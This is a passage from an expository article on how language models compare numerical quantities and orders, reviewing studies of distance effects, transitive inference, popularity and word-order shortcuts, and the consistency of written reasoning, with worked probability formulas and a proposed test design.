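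Mistral's vectors had the same logarithmic pattern, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. When Cacioli gave it plain digits to compare, it scored 50% because it kept choosing the option in the same position. Llama and Mistral also scored at chance when comparing durations or distances, even though their vectors for these were orderly. Those questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed at converting units rather than comparing sizes. Still, an orderly arrangement of vectors clearly doesn't guarantee that a model will use it to answer.

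Yuchi and colleagues came to a similar conclusion by asking models which of two numbers in mixed notation was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time, and its mistakes were most common when the numbers were close. Seven smaller models scored 50 to 70%. The researchers had access to the smaller models' internal vectors, and trained a simple formula, called a linear probe, to estimate each number's size from them. For one of these models, Mistral-7B, the typical error was 2.3% on artificial test questions and 19% on text from scientific papers. When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing the probes' estimates was no better than chance at identifying the larger one.

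That looks like the noisy estimates in the derivation above, but the networks contained more information than these estimates. A second probe, trained to read directly which number was larger, was right more than 90% of the time, and for four of the seven models it did much better on close pairs than the recovered sizes allowed. So the smaller models had apparently made the comparison internally but did not use it in their answers. Training them on such questions raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%.

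### Other causes of trouble with close values

A number is also a string of digits, and two numbers can be close in value but not as strings, or the reverse. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Distance on a logarithmic scale explained 61% of the variation in the ratings. Edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other, explained 21% by itself, and the two together explained 73%.

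Shared digits can lead a model to the wrong answer. In one test, a model had to choose whether 685 or 791 parts per million was closer to a target chemical concentration of 785. The right answer is 791, but 685 differs from the target by only one digit. On such questions, Llama-3.1-8b chose the wrong number 37% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.02% of the time. For a weaker model, then, a plot of accuracy against the gap in years may be uneven for reasons unrelated to recall. For example, the ages 79 and 80 are one year apart but share no digits, while 70 and 80 are ten years apart and share their last digit.

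Units can cause a distance effect in another way. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and dropped sharply as they became nearly equal. This pattern is consistent with the models converting both quantities to the same unit, with some noise, and then comparing them.

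However, a much cruder method would give the same curve. A model could check which number is larger and which unit is larger, then add up the two cues. When two lengths in different units are nearly equal, the one in the larger unit has the smaller number, so the cues always disagree. When the lengths are far apart, the cues agree more often, or one clearly outweighs the other.

Sasaki and colleagues tested this by predicting how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other. For close pairs of metric lengths, the true difference explained only 2% of the variation in the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. A rule based only on which number and which unit was larger explained 76%. Altering the parts of the network's internal activity that tracked these two cues also shifted the answers more reliably than altering the parts that tracked the converted lengths. Other models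 and units gave similar results.

A tester who found only the drop in accuracy could easily have concluded that these models were converting units internally. Comparing 110 cm with both 120 cm and 1.2 m would help, because the true gap is the same but the cues conflict only in the second pair, where the larger number has the smaller unit. If accuracy is much lower on that pair, the gap cannot be the only cause of the errors, although the difficulty of converting units might also contribute.

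## Does the distance effect show step-by-step work or a stored order?

The comparisons so far have involved quantities such as ages and lengths, but a person can know which of two things ranks higher without knowing a value for either. Most people could say that a windmill is larger than a toaster, even if they have never compared the two and don't know how tall a windmill is. It takes more work to deduce that Leo is taller than Zoe from three clues: Owen is taller than Zoe, Leo is taller than Max, and Max is taller than Owen.

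Both conclusions are transitive inferences, which derive a new relation (A ranks above C) from known ones (A ranks above B, and B above C). In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim, Pavlick and Frank use these examples to distinguish two strategies. The geometric strategy reads the answer from a stored order in one comparison. The algebraic strategy works through the premises one at a time until it connects the two items. The geometric strategy should produce the ordinary distance effect, while the algebraic strategy should produce a reverse distance effect, in which accuracy falls as the items get further apart.

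### Why the predictions are opposite

Distance here means distance in rank, so neighbours are one apart. Suppose a model has stored a position for each item on an internal line, and the difference between two positions is subject to noise with standard deviation σ. By the same reasoning as for the noisy ages, its accuracy at distance *d* is

P(correct) = Φ(*d*/σ).

With σ = 3, this is 63% for neighbours and 98% for items six ranks apart.

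A network can acquire such a line even if its training covers only neighbours. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, gives a mathematical account of why. Write *s*ᵢ for the score that decides where item *i* ranks, and suppose training pushes the scores of neighbours at least γ apart. The gaps add up, so

*s*ᵢ₊*d* − *s*ᵢ ≥ *d*γ.

The widest gaps are therefore between distant items, which the network has never compared. Singh trained one-layer networks on neighbouring pairs from arbitrary orders of 10 to 20 items. The item vectors came to lie roughly along a line in the right order, and the networks' confidence rose with distance even when accuracy was at its maximum. The pattern was temporary, and Singh measured it at the point in training when the networks did best on distant pairs. Still, the items were meaningless tokens with no values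 attached, so a distance effect does not require a model to recall values.

Now suppose a model has no stored order and must connect the two items through *d* premises. Each step succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the model guesses if any step fails. All the steps succeed with probability *q*ᵈ, so

P(correct) = *q*ᵈ + (1 − *q*ᵈ)/2.

Russin and colleagues assume instead that no step fails but the model may run out of steps. Its limit is chosen at random from one to five steps, and it guesses if that isn't enough. It may also start in the wrong direction, but if it reaches the end of the order, it can still answer because the other item must lie on the other side. Neighbouring pairs need no steps because a premise states the answer. The last column of the table shows the results of applying these rules to an order of nine items, excluding questions about the first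 and last items.

| Distance in rank | Stored order, σ = 3 | Chain with *q* = 0.9 | Walk of one to five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 84% | 86% | 82.5% |
| 6 | 98% | 77% | 75% |

The curves nearly meet at a distance of three, so a tester needs both close and distant pairs to tell the strategies apart.

Step-by-step work does not always produce a reverse effect. Russin and colleagues trained small networks to write out their steps using four procedures. More distant pairs took more steps with three of the procedures. They took slightly fewer with the fourth, in which the network wrote down its conclusion so far at each step, perhaps because the networks had found a shortcut. A network might also combine premises in parallel within a single forward pass. It could join six premises into three pairs, then join the results, and finish in three rounds instead of five.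 Its accuracy would then fall more slowly with distance than the formula suggests.

### Familiar orders and new premises

To isolate each strategy, Russin and colleagues used two tests. In one, the order of the items was already familiar and the prompt contained no useful information. In the other, the items were new and the prompt gave the order within each neighbouring pair, with the pairs listed in scrambled order. They gave versions of both tests to small networks, people and language models.

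The ten small networks, each with four layers, first learned to solve problems by writing out steps, and then learned one order of seven items from questions about neighbouring items. Their accuracy rose with the distance between items on the familiar order and fell with distance on new premises. But the researchers measured accuracy on new premises after the networks had written between one and five steps, so the fall comes from written reasoning. It confirms that step-by-step work can produce this pattern, but doesn't show that a network does the same work internally.

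Forty adults then learned how some aliens ranked seven objects by preference. After 100 practice questions, they answered 40 questions about these familiar objects with the clues hidden and 40 about new objects with the clues on display. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77% for the familiar objects and 78% for the new ones, but each extra rank of distance raised the odds of a correct answer by about a third for the familiar objects and lowered them by about a third for the new ones.

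People also took longer over distant pairs when the objects were new, from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair. With familiar objects they took 2 or 3 seconds whatever the distance. Of the 40 people, 39 slowed down at greater distances on new premises. Accuracy varied more from person to person, and only 22 people showed both the ordinary effect on the familiar order and the reverse effect on the new ones.

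The strategy a network learns depends on its training. In another experiment, small networks saw 100 different orders of the same items. When a few orders dominated, the networks did well on those and poorly on new premises. When all the orders were equally common, the reverse was true. With distributions between these extremes, the same networks did well on both. A language model's training text gives much the same ranking of countries by population every time, so one would expect it to learn a stored order.

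### Language models that answer at once

Language models provide a closer test of latent reasoning. Russin and colleagues asked 22 open-weight models, with one to 70 billion parameters, to judge whether a statement was true or false. They took the answer from a single forward pass, by checking whether "true" or "false" had the higher probability, so the models could not write anything first.

Familiar facts produced the ordinary distance effect in 82 of the 110 combinations of model and quantity. The choice of items made the effect easier to see, because after a pilot with Qwen3-32B, one of the 22 models, the researchers spaced the items so that accuracy would be near chance for neighbours and nearly perfect for the most distant pairs. This spacing could not create an effect in a model whose accuracy doesn't depend on the gap, but it partly determined the size of the effect.

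For new premises, each prompt listed 10 statements such as "Bob > Mike", which together ranked 11 people by height. The researchers report the reverse effect, in which accuracy falls with distance, in 15 of 18 models in one place and in 15 of 22 in another. The first count includes only models that also showed accuracy rising with distance on familiar facts. It uses the slope across all six distances, averages in a second set of problems about invented cities, and leaves out four models that did no better than chance on familiar facts. The second count covers all 22 models but uses only new premises, and compares only the closest pairs with the most distant. The two groups of 15 may not contain the same models.

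Leaving out four models makes sense when testing whether one model can use both strategies. For the reverse effect alone, 15 of 22 is the fairer figure, but if each model were equally likely to go either way, at least 15 would show the effect about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests because several models come from the same family and are likely to behave alike.

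Neither count can distinguish chaining from copying, because the prompt states the answer at a distance of one. A model that copied stated answers and guessed the rest would score 100% at that distance and 50% at every other. It would do worse at six than at one, and a line fitted through its six scores would fall by about seven percentage points per rank, without any chaining.

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on questions about neighbours whose order the prompt supplied. The networks learned to find the matching pair and copy its label. On other pairs they did no better than chance, unless the pair included an item from one end of the order. Because copying works only for neighbours, a fall in accuracy between distances of two and six would be better evidence of chaining than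 a fall that begins at one.

Russin and colleagues have better evidence that distance measures the number of steps when models can write out their reasoning. In 18 of the 19 models for which they could estimate it, the amount of written reasoning needed for new premises rose with distance and exceeded the amount needed for familiar facts. They also counted the inferences two models wrote. A pair at distance *d* needs *d* − 1 inferences, and on new premises both models made at least 90% of them within 512 tokens at every distance. A reverse effect in immediate answers might come from the same steps happening internally, but this evidence comes from models that wrote out their reasoning.

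Results from an older model seem to contradict the reverse effect. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on orders of seven items, with the neighbouring pairs listed in the prompt. GPT-4o did best on the listed pairs. Measured against that baseline, its accuracy on the other pairs tended to rise with distance in all six versions of the test. Two of the versions used strings of random characters, so GPT-4o could not have had a stored order for them.

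The items at the ends may explain the distance effect. The largest item never appears as the smaller one in a premise, so a model can get its pairs right from that alone. In an order of seven items, a third of the neighbouring pairs include an end item, but every pair at a distance of five or six does. Russin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking only about the middle seven of 11 items.

Even without end items, new premises do not always produce a reverse effect. When Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs in training, their networks learned to infer the answers from the prompt in one pass, with no distance effect in either direction. Networks first trained on linear regression showed the ordinary effect, apparently because they built an order from the prompt and read the answer from it.

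Russin and colleagues expected models to work through the premises step by step instead, because this usually requires only some of the premises, while building a whole order requires all of them. That is a good reason for a person to work step by step, but a language model processes the entire prompt anyway, and they acknowledge that this makes the reverse effect surprising. They suggest that the models have too few layers to complete long chains, or that a method of handling long chains in one pass is hard to learn. If either is right, stronger models may not show the effect. Performance that stays the same at every distance would then be hard to interpret, since it could come from a model that completes every step or from one that builds an order first.

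### When the premises contradict what the model has learned

The two strategies can also give conflicting answers. Russin and colleagues gave models statements about familiar items, such as US states ranked by population, and told them to use only those statements. The statements matched the real order, reversed it or shuffled it. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and quantity, immediate answers were more accurate when the statements matched the real order than when they reversed it. Models that did better without any statements tended to do worse with reversed ones, as expected if a stronger stored order interferes more. Allowing 1,024 tokens of written reasoning raised accuracy on reversed statements by at least 10 percentage points in 89 of the 110 combinations.

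Reversed premises are a poor place to look for a reverse distance effect, because a model that ignores them and answers from its stored order would show one without taking any steps. Marked against the prompt, its accuracy would be 1 − Φ(*d*/σ), which for σ = 3 is 37% at a distance of one, 16% at three and 2% at six. Accuracy below 50% is the sign that a model is doing this. The small networks did score below chance on reversed premises when they answered immediately, except on neighbouring pairs. The language models rarely fell far below chance, so they probably weren't just ignoring the prompt.

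People showed a similar conflict when 99 adults read statements that put nine animals in order of weight. Accuracy rose with distance for the 49 who saw true statements and fell for the 50 who saw shuffled ones. Much of the fall was between the pairs that a statement covered directly and all the others. Accuracy dropped from 95% at a distance of one to between 83% and 87% at greater distances when the statements gave the two animals' real order, and from 76% to between 56% and 61% when they reversed it. People would produce a similar pattern if they read off the stated answers and struggled with the rest. Response times are better evidence that they worked through the statements, since the typical person in the shuffled group took about 10% longer for each extra rank of distance.

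### Removing each strategy from Qwen3-32B

If the two strategies rely on different parts of a network, it should be possible to damage one without damaging the other. Russin and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B by targeting the stored order. They took the vectors for countries, cities and US states, found the direction that best tracked rank, and erased each item's position along it at every layer and every mention. Accuracy on familiar facts fell, and the distance effect largely disappeared for the US states. Accuracy after written reasoning did not fall. Erasing a random direction made little difference.

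To target step-by-step reasoning, they disabled 32 of the model's 4,096 attention heads, the units that make up each layer's attention part, by replacing each head's output with its average. They chose the heads that attended most to the relevant premises while the model wrote out its inferences. Accuracy after reasoning fell on both reversed and new premises, while accuracy on familiar facts hardly changed. Disabling 32 random heads had little effect.

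This is good evidence that answers from memory and answers from written reasoning depend on different parts of the network. It is much weaker evidence about latent reasoning, because the researchers picked the heads by their role in written reasoning and measured the damage after the model had written up to 1,024 tokens. They did not repeat the test on immediate answers to new premises, where a reverse distance effect might reveal unwritten steps.

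The evidence for a stored order is also weaker in Qwen3-32B than in the small networks. When the researchers flipped the rank direction in the small networks, the answers tended to reverse, and so did the distance effect. Flipping it in Qwen3-32B did not push accuracy below chance, and writing a different order along the same direction changed the answers only slightly. Qwen3-32B evidently depends on the direction to answer well, but the direction does not control its answers as a complete stored order should. The model may store part of the order elsewhere, or the edits may have disrupted other information it needs.

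### Ranks or values?

If this account is right, the ordinary distance effect on familiar facts points to one comparison of stored positions. That makes it weak evidence for a chain of hops, although a model could still have combined two facts. A model has to retrieve two positions and compare them to use a stored order, or retrieve two numbers and compare them to compare populations. In both cases it can retrieve the two values in parallel before comparing them, and it doesn't need more steps when the items are further apart.

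The accuracy curves can be identical too. Russin and colleagues spaced their countries so that each had about 1.62 times the population of the one ranked below it. Suppose a model recalls the logarithm of each population with independent errors of standard deviation *s*. Two countries *d* ranks apart differ by *d* ln 1.62 on this scale, so

P(correct) = Φ(*d* ln 1.62 / (*s*√2)).

This is the stored-order formula with σ = *s*√2 / ln 1.62. A σ of 3 corresponds to an *s* of about 1.02, so the recalled populations are typically wrong by a factor of up to 2.8. A model that recalls populations this roughly would produce the same curve as one with noisy ranks, and more questions with the same spacing would not distinguish them.

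Erasing the rank direction doesn't show whether the model works step by step or uses a stored order, because a direction that tracks a country's rank will also track its population. The network may not represent the two separately. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found that shifting a person's vector along a "birth year" direction shifted the year the model gave, and *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) links comparisons of birth years and latitudes to a small number of such directions. A useful check would be to erase the rank direction and then ask the model for each country's population. If it still gave accurate figures but could no longer compare countries, that would favour a separate stored order.

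Shaki and colleagues found no ordinary distance effect in GPT-3 for months or letters, which have an order but no numerical values. This suggests that rank alone was not enough to produce the effect. Singh suggests that months may lack it because they form a cycle, with December next to January, which doesn't fit on a line. In a small Qwen model, the vectors for months tracked their order only weakly, with a correlation of 0.41, compared with about 0.81 for digits. But a cycle can't explain the result for letters, because the alphabet has a beginning and an end. Rank alone can produce a distance effect in a network trained for the purpose, but it may not do so for every order a language model has learned.

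A more direct test uses pairs for which the gaps in rank and value predict different results. In 2024 New York had about 1.5 times the population of Pennsylvania but ranked only one place above it among US states. Pennsylvania had only about 1.3 times the population of Michigan but ranked five places above it. New York against Pennsylvania should therefore be the easier comparison if accuracy depends on value, and the harder one if it depends on rank. A tester would need many such pairs, partly because New York is much more famous than the other two states.

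Testers can also ask questions that a ranking cannot answer, such as whether Spain has more than three times as many people as Belgium. To answer, a model needs some measure of how far apart the two populations are and must compare it with three. If its accuracy fell as the true ratio approached three, the distance effect would be better evidence that the model was combining values, since the larger country ranks first whether the ratio is close to three or far from it.

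## Could popularity or word order explain how models compare things?

A model that says the Nile is longer than the Danube may have recalled two lengths or used a stored order. It may also have picked the Nile because that river is more famous, or because the question named it last. People rely on fame too. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes research in which people judged which of two cities had the larger population. When they recognised only one of the cities, they typically chose it 93% of the time. Choosing the recognised city is reasonable because newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones.

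Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, measured how much language models depend on cues such as popularity and word order. They also asked each model for the values being compared, so they could check whether its choices matched its own numbers.

### Ten quantities and ten models

The models had to compare elements by atomic number, buildings and mountains by height, cities and countries by population, rivers by length, chilli peppers by heat, stadiums by capacity, universities by enrolment and people by social media followers. For most of these categories, the researchers took about 1,000 of the best-known examples from Wikidata, a public database. They paired each item with a random one from the lower half of the ranking and another from the upper half, so the test included both near ties and easy pairs. Probably nobody has written down a comparison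 of most of these pairs, so the models probably hadn't memorised the answers.

The ten models came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families and had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they answered without written reasoning. Each pair appeared in 12 prompts, which used six wordings with the items in both orders. Three wordings asked for the larger item and three for the smaller. The researchers also asked for each item's value in three ways and kept the model's most confident answer.

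They then calculated three measures:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons that the model gets right.
- Numerical accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model's own estimates put the two items in the right order.
- Internal consistency is the share of comparisons in which the model's choice agrees with its own estimates.

For example, Qwen3-32B estimated that the river Breg is 120 km long and the Krka 76 km. The true lengths are 49 km and 73 km. If the model chose the Krka as the longer river, this would count towards its pairwise accuracy but against its numerical accuracy and its internal consistency.

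Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy, so the models often chose wrongly when their own estimates would have given the right answer. The smallest models barely beat chance on the comparisons. Larger models did better, but not always because they knew more, since Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much bigger models.

Some of this gap may come from the scoring. When a reply contained several numbers, the researchers used the one closest to the truth. They also dropped comparisons for which a model gave no usable answer. For Llama3-8B this removed 11% of the comparisons on average and almost half for one quantity, perhaps including many of the items it knew least about. But an earlier study, *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, found the same weakness when Llama3-8B compared the birth years of people whose birth years it had given correctly. Its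 accuracy ranged from 50% to 76% depending on the wording, so missing knowledge can't be the main problem.

### Separating fame, word order and knowledge

Lehmann and colleagues looked at three surface cues. The first is popularity, which they measured by page views. The second is mention order, or which item the question names first. The third is word association, or whether an item's name tends to appear near words such as "longest" or "tallest", which they estimated from a standard set of word vectors.

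These cues are hard to separate because they often agree with each other and with the truth. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, and for the same reason its name often appears near the word "highest". So the researchers sorted the comparisons into 16 groups according to whether the larger item is more popular, whether it comes first, whether its name is more strongly associated with large size, and whether the model's own estimates put the pair in the right order. They then drew the same number of comparisons from each group. In this balanced set, each cue points to the right answer half the time, regardless of the other cues.

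Balancing discarded a lot of data. For countries, only 77 to 288 of roughly 4,700 answers remained for each model. The results for single quantities are therefore much less certain than the averages.

A risk ratio measures the effect of each cue. It is the model's accuracy when the cue points to the right answer divided by its accuracy when the cue points to the wrong one. If a model is right 75% of the time when the larger item is more popular and 60% of the time when it is less popular, the ratio for popularity is 0.75/0.60 = 1.25. A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference.

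Mention order was the strongest of the three surface cues in every model. Its ratio was almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, meaning that the model was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The ratio for the model's own estimates rose with size to about 1.5 in the largest models, but was lower than the ratio for mention order in most small and medium-sized models. Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing ratios between models, because the same gain in percentage points produces a larger ratio when a model starts from lower accuracy.

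Order had the largest effect, but it is easier to control for than fame. If every pair appears in both orders, a model that always picks the first item scores exactly 50%. Picking the more famous item, however, often gives the right answer, and reversing the question doesn't change which item is more famous.

### Predicting choices from surface cues

Lehmann and colleagues also tried to predict each model's choices without using its numerical estimates. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that converts cues into a probability, using only popularity, word association and any general preference for the first or second item. It predicted between 59% and 70% of choices, depending on the model. It predicted more choices than the models' own estimates did for the smallest models, but fewer for the larger ones.

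That comparison slightly favours the regression. The researchers fitted it to each model's choices, separately for each quantity and wording, while the rule based on estimates had no parameters to fit. If a model picks the first item 70% of the time simply because it comes first, the regression can be right 70% of the time by always predicting "first". The estimates can't capture this bias, even if they determine all the remaining choices.

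The regression can also predict a model's choices when the model doesn't use the cues. Light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are better known than most heavy ones, so the more popular element has the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs. If a model recalled every atomic number and compared them correctly, a regression that always predicted "the less popular element" would get 76% of its choices right. The regression scored 74 to 75% on elements for the three largest models, which is what one would expect if they used correct atomic numbers rather than the cues.

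Cases where the surface cues and a model's own estimates predict different answers are more useful evidence. In these cases, the smallest Llama and OLMo models followed the cues more often, while larger models followed their estimates more often. Answers that followed the estimates were usually right, and those that followed the cues were usually wrong. When the cues, the estimates and the model's answer all agreed, the researchers reversed the order of the two items and asked again. In nearly all the models, about 30% of these answers stayed with the estimates even though the regression now predicted the other item. Many of the smaller models' other answers changed when the order was reversed.

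Larger models were also more likely to follow their estimates when the estimates were far apart and fairly accurate. In one-billion-parameter models, the gap between the estimates was only about 0.04 standard deviations wider when the choice followed the estimates than when it followed the cues, compared with about 0.79 in 32-billion-parameter models. Lehmann and colleagues take this to mean that larger models choose strategically between knowledge and shortcuts, and suggest that this may be an early form of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

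A simpler explanation is that the models always combine both. Suppose a model compares two noisy ages at death, as in the earlier derivation, but adds a bonus of *b* years to whoever the question names first. If that person really did live longer, by *d* years, its accuracy is

P(correct) = Φ((*d* + *b*) / (σ√2)),

and if the question names that person second, it is Φ((*d* − *b*) / (σ√2)). With σ and *b* both equal to five years, a model comparing ages one year apart is right 80% of the time in one order and 29% in the other. With a gap of 20 years, it is right at least 98% of the time in both. Its answers follow word order on close pairs and its own numbers on distant ones, yet it makes the same calculation every time. A small model with very noisy estimates or a large bonus would show little change with the gap. Lehmann and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as descriptive,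 and it doesn't distinguish a model that switches strategy from one that adds up the evidence.

### How fame can produce a distance effect

A model that has stored none of the values can still do better on pairs whose values are far apart. China has a far larger population than Iceland and is also far more famous, but when two countries have similar populations, either may be the more famous. A model that always picks the more famous country will therefore do well when the populations are far apart and little better than chance when they are close.

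To see how strong the effect could be, suppose that fame and the logarithm of population are normally distributed across countries, with correlation ρ. If *d* is the gap between two log populations in standard deviations, picking the more famous country is right with probability

P(correct) = Φ(*ρd* / √(2(1 − ρ²))).

This is the formula for comparing two noisy estimates, with σ = √(1 − ρ²)/ρ. The two curves have exactly the same shape, so we could not distinguish this shortcut from rough recall using only accuracy and distance, however much data we had.

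In Lehmann and colleagues' data, the more popular country is the larger one in 68% of pairs, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.54. At that ρ, always choosing the more popular country would be right about 54% of the time when the two sizes differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, 67% when they differ by one, 82% by two and 91% by three.

Popularity predicts size better for some quantities than for others, which makes it possible to test whether models rely on it. The more popular item is larger in 65% of pairs of stadiums and 63% of pairs of cities, but in only 50% of pairs of buildings. A model that always picks the more popular item as the larger should show an ordinary distance effect for stadiums and cities, and 50% accuracy at every distance for buildings. For elements it should show a reverse effect, with accuracy falling far below chance as the atomic numbers get further apart.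 If a model showed the ordinary effect for elements, a general rule that popular things are larger could not be the cause, though the model might have learned a separate rule that obscure elements are heavier.

Lehmann and colleagues do not plot accuracy against the gap, even though they included near ties on purpose. They do find that larger models follow their own estimates more on distant pairs, but this finding concerns which cue the choice agrees with, not how often the choice is right. Their code is public, so someone could check the curves for buildings and elements.

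The link between gap and fame also makes the popularity ratio harder to interpret, because the balanced set does not equalise the gaps. Pairs in which the larger item is more famous tend to have wider gaps, which make them easier regardless of fame. Under the assumptions above, a model that ignored fame and got 70% of random country comparisons right would still have a popularity ratio of about 1.1. Balancing on the model's own estimates removes some of this bias, but probably not all. So the popularity effect of 1.1 to 1.25 may be partly due to gap size. Word order doesn't have this problem because every pair appeared in both orders.

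Fame is not the only cause of the distance effect. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, added new tokens to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and taught the models an arbitrary order for them. Accuracy rose with distance even though the tokens appeared in no other text and so could not be famous.

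The distance effect also appears in a large model that reasons before answering. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, set to high reasoning effort, judge which of two candidates had the higher value of some property. The model was near chance when the values were similar and right about 65% of the time when they were furthest apart. Written reasoning doesn't remove the effect if a model has only a rough idea of the values.

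### Written reasoning makes the choices more consistent

If a model knows two values but fails to use them, asking it to write them down should help. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by letting three Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens before answering. Pairwise accuracy rose by five to nine percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost as much. In the balanced set, the effects of fame, order and word association became negligible for the two larger models, but Qwen3-1.7B still depended heavily on order.

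Internal consistency stayed well below 100%, partly because the models did not always use the same numbers in their reasoning that they gave when asked directly. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B estimated that Mount Davis is 2,160 metres high and the Grand Colombier 1,686 metres. In its reasoning it put them at 1,482 and 1,547 metres, and correctly concluded that Mount Davis is lower. This answer counts as inconsistent with its earlier estimates, although the model did compare two numbers.

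In other examples, the written reasoning looks more like a shortcut. While comparing the Breg with the Krka, the same model repeatedly changed its answer. It wrote that the Krka is famous for its waterfalls, which would make sense if the Krka were longer, because longer rivers can have more features. The researchers also saw models that seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. They read only a sample of the reasoning and did not count how often this happened.

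Reversing a question can even change the facts a model states. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked GPT-4o whether Zhao E died earlier than Bernard degli Uberti. In all ten replies, the model described Zhao E as a woman of the Eastern Han dynasty, which ended in 220, and answered correctly. When the question named Bernard first, six of ten replies described Zhao E as a twelfth-century poet. The name can refer to more than one person, and the order of the question apparently influenced which one the model described.

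### An early test without fame

One way to remove differences in fame is to use fictional people. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, randomly assigning each a birth date, university, subject of study and other attributes. They trained small networks on five versions of each biography, which differed in wording and sentence order. Every person had the same number of biographies in the training data, and people's names were unrelated to their birth months or subjects.

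The networks recalled birth dates nearly 100% of the time and subjects 98% of the time. The researchers then trained them to compare people, using up to half of the population, and tested them on the rest. One task was to say whose birth month came later in the year. For another, each of 100 subjects had an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, and the networks had to say whose subject was luckier.

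| Task | Guessing | Immediate answer | After writing both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare birth months | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Compare the luckiness of subjects | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Subtract one luckiness score from the other | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The networks knew the luckiness scores well enough to compare subjects once they had written down the names. They failed only when they had to retrieve both subjects and compare them internally. Including written facts in half of the training examples hardly improved the immediate answers, which reached 55.0% accuracy on luckiness. A larger network was still close to chance after 2.5 million training examples.

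Allen-Zhu and Li thought this weakness might be inherent to language models and hard to fix by making them bigger. As further evidence, they tested GPT-4 on real people from Wikipedia whose birth dates it could give 99% of the time. Without written reasoning, it correctly identified who was born first in 71.1% of comparisons between people born from 1900 to 1950, but in only 52.3% of comparisons between people born from 1900 to 1910. They suggested that GPT-4 had seen more relevant examples for the wider period.

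The distance effect could explain most of this drop, because people born in the same decade have closer birth dates. If births are spread evenly over each period, the average gap falls from about 17 years to just over three. With a σ of about 19 years, the formula for two noisy values gives 71% for the wider period and predicts 55% for the narrower one, close to the observed 52.3%. But GPT-4 could almost always state the exact date, so missing knowledge can't account for a typical error of 19 years. The noise would have to arise when the model compared the dates, unless it relied on a rough estimate of each person's era instead.

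Later results make an inherent limit look unlikely. Lehmann and colleagues' largest models did use their own numbers without writing them down, though imperfectly. Even on two-hop questions, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% correctly in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. Writing out the intermediate steps remains much more reliable. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) found that GPT-5 at high reasoning effort put lists of up to 43 items in chronological order without a mistake.

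### A stronger comparison test

A better test would use familiar facts but keep some of the control that invented people provide. It needs a quantity that a model can calculate from facts it has learned but that is unlikely to appear as a ranking in its training data. *SAFE* (2026) separates comparisons of values that a model can look up directly, such as dates, from those it must calculate, such as lifespans. But biographies often state a person's age at death, so a less commonly stated quantity would be safer, such as how many years someone lived after winning a Nobel Prize.

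For example, Hermann Hesse won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1946 and died in 1962, 16 years later. John Steinbeck won it in 1962 and died in 1968, six years later. To work out that Hesse lived longer after winning, a model must recall four dates, do two subtractions and compare the results, all without writing out its reasoning.

First, the tester asks the model for each laureate's year separately, in several wordings, and keeps only laureates for whom the answers are stable. Unstable estimates would add noise to the results and could make it look as though the model wasn't using its knowledge. The tester should also exclude names that could refer to several people.

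Next, the tester matches the members of each pair for fame. Wikipedia page views are the easiest measure, but people may become more or less famous after the model's training ends. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the model's own popularity ratings and counts of how often the training text mentions something. Those counts are possible with OLMo because its training data is public. The tester could use several of these measures and keep only pairs that are close on all of them.

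A model could still use a cruder shortcut, because people who died later or won earlier tend to have lived longer after their prize. The tester can deal with this by using only pairs in which one person both won later and died later, as Steinbeck did, so that the two cues always conflict. If each cue is right in half of the pairs, a model that relies on only one will score 50%.

The tester then asks who in each pair died later and who lived longer after winning. Each question appears with the names in both orders. It also appears in a reversed form ("who died earlier?"), because Lehmann and colleagues found that most models did worse when asked for the smaller item.

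Finally, the tester plots accuracy against the gap between the model's own estimates as well as the true gap. Suppose a model gives 1950 as the year Hesse died. He would then have lived only four years after his prize, so a model that combines its estimates should wrongly choose Steinbeck. As with francium in the Tesla example, this mistake would be strong evidence of composition. For these pairs, the tester should check whether the choice agrees with the estimates as well as whether it is right.

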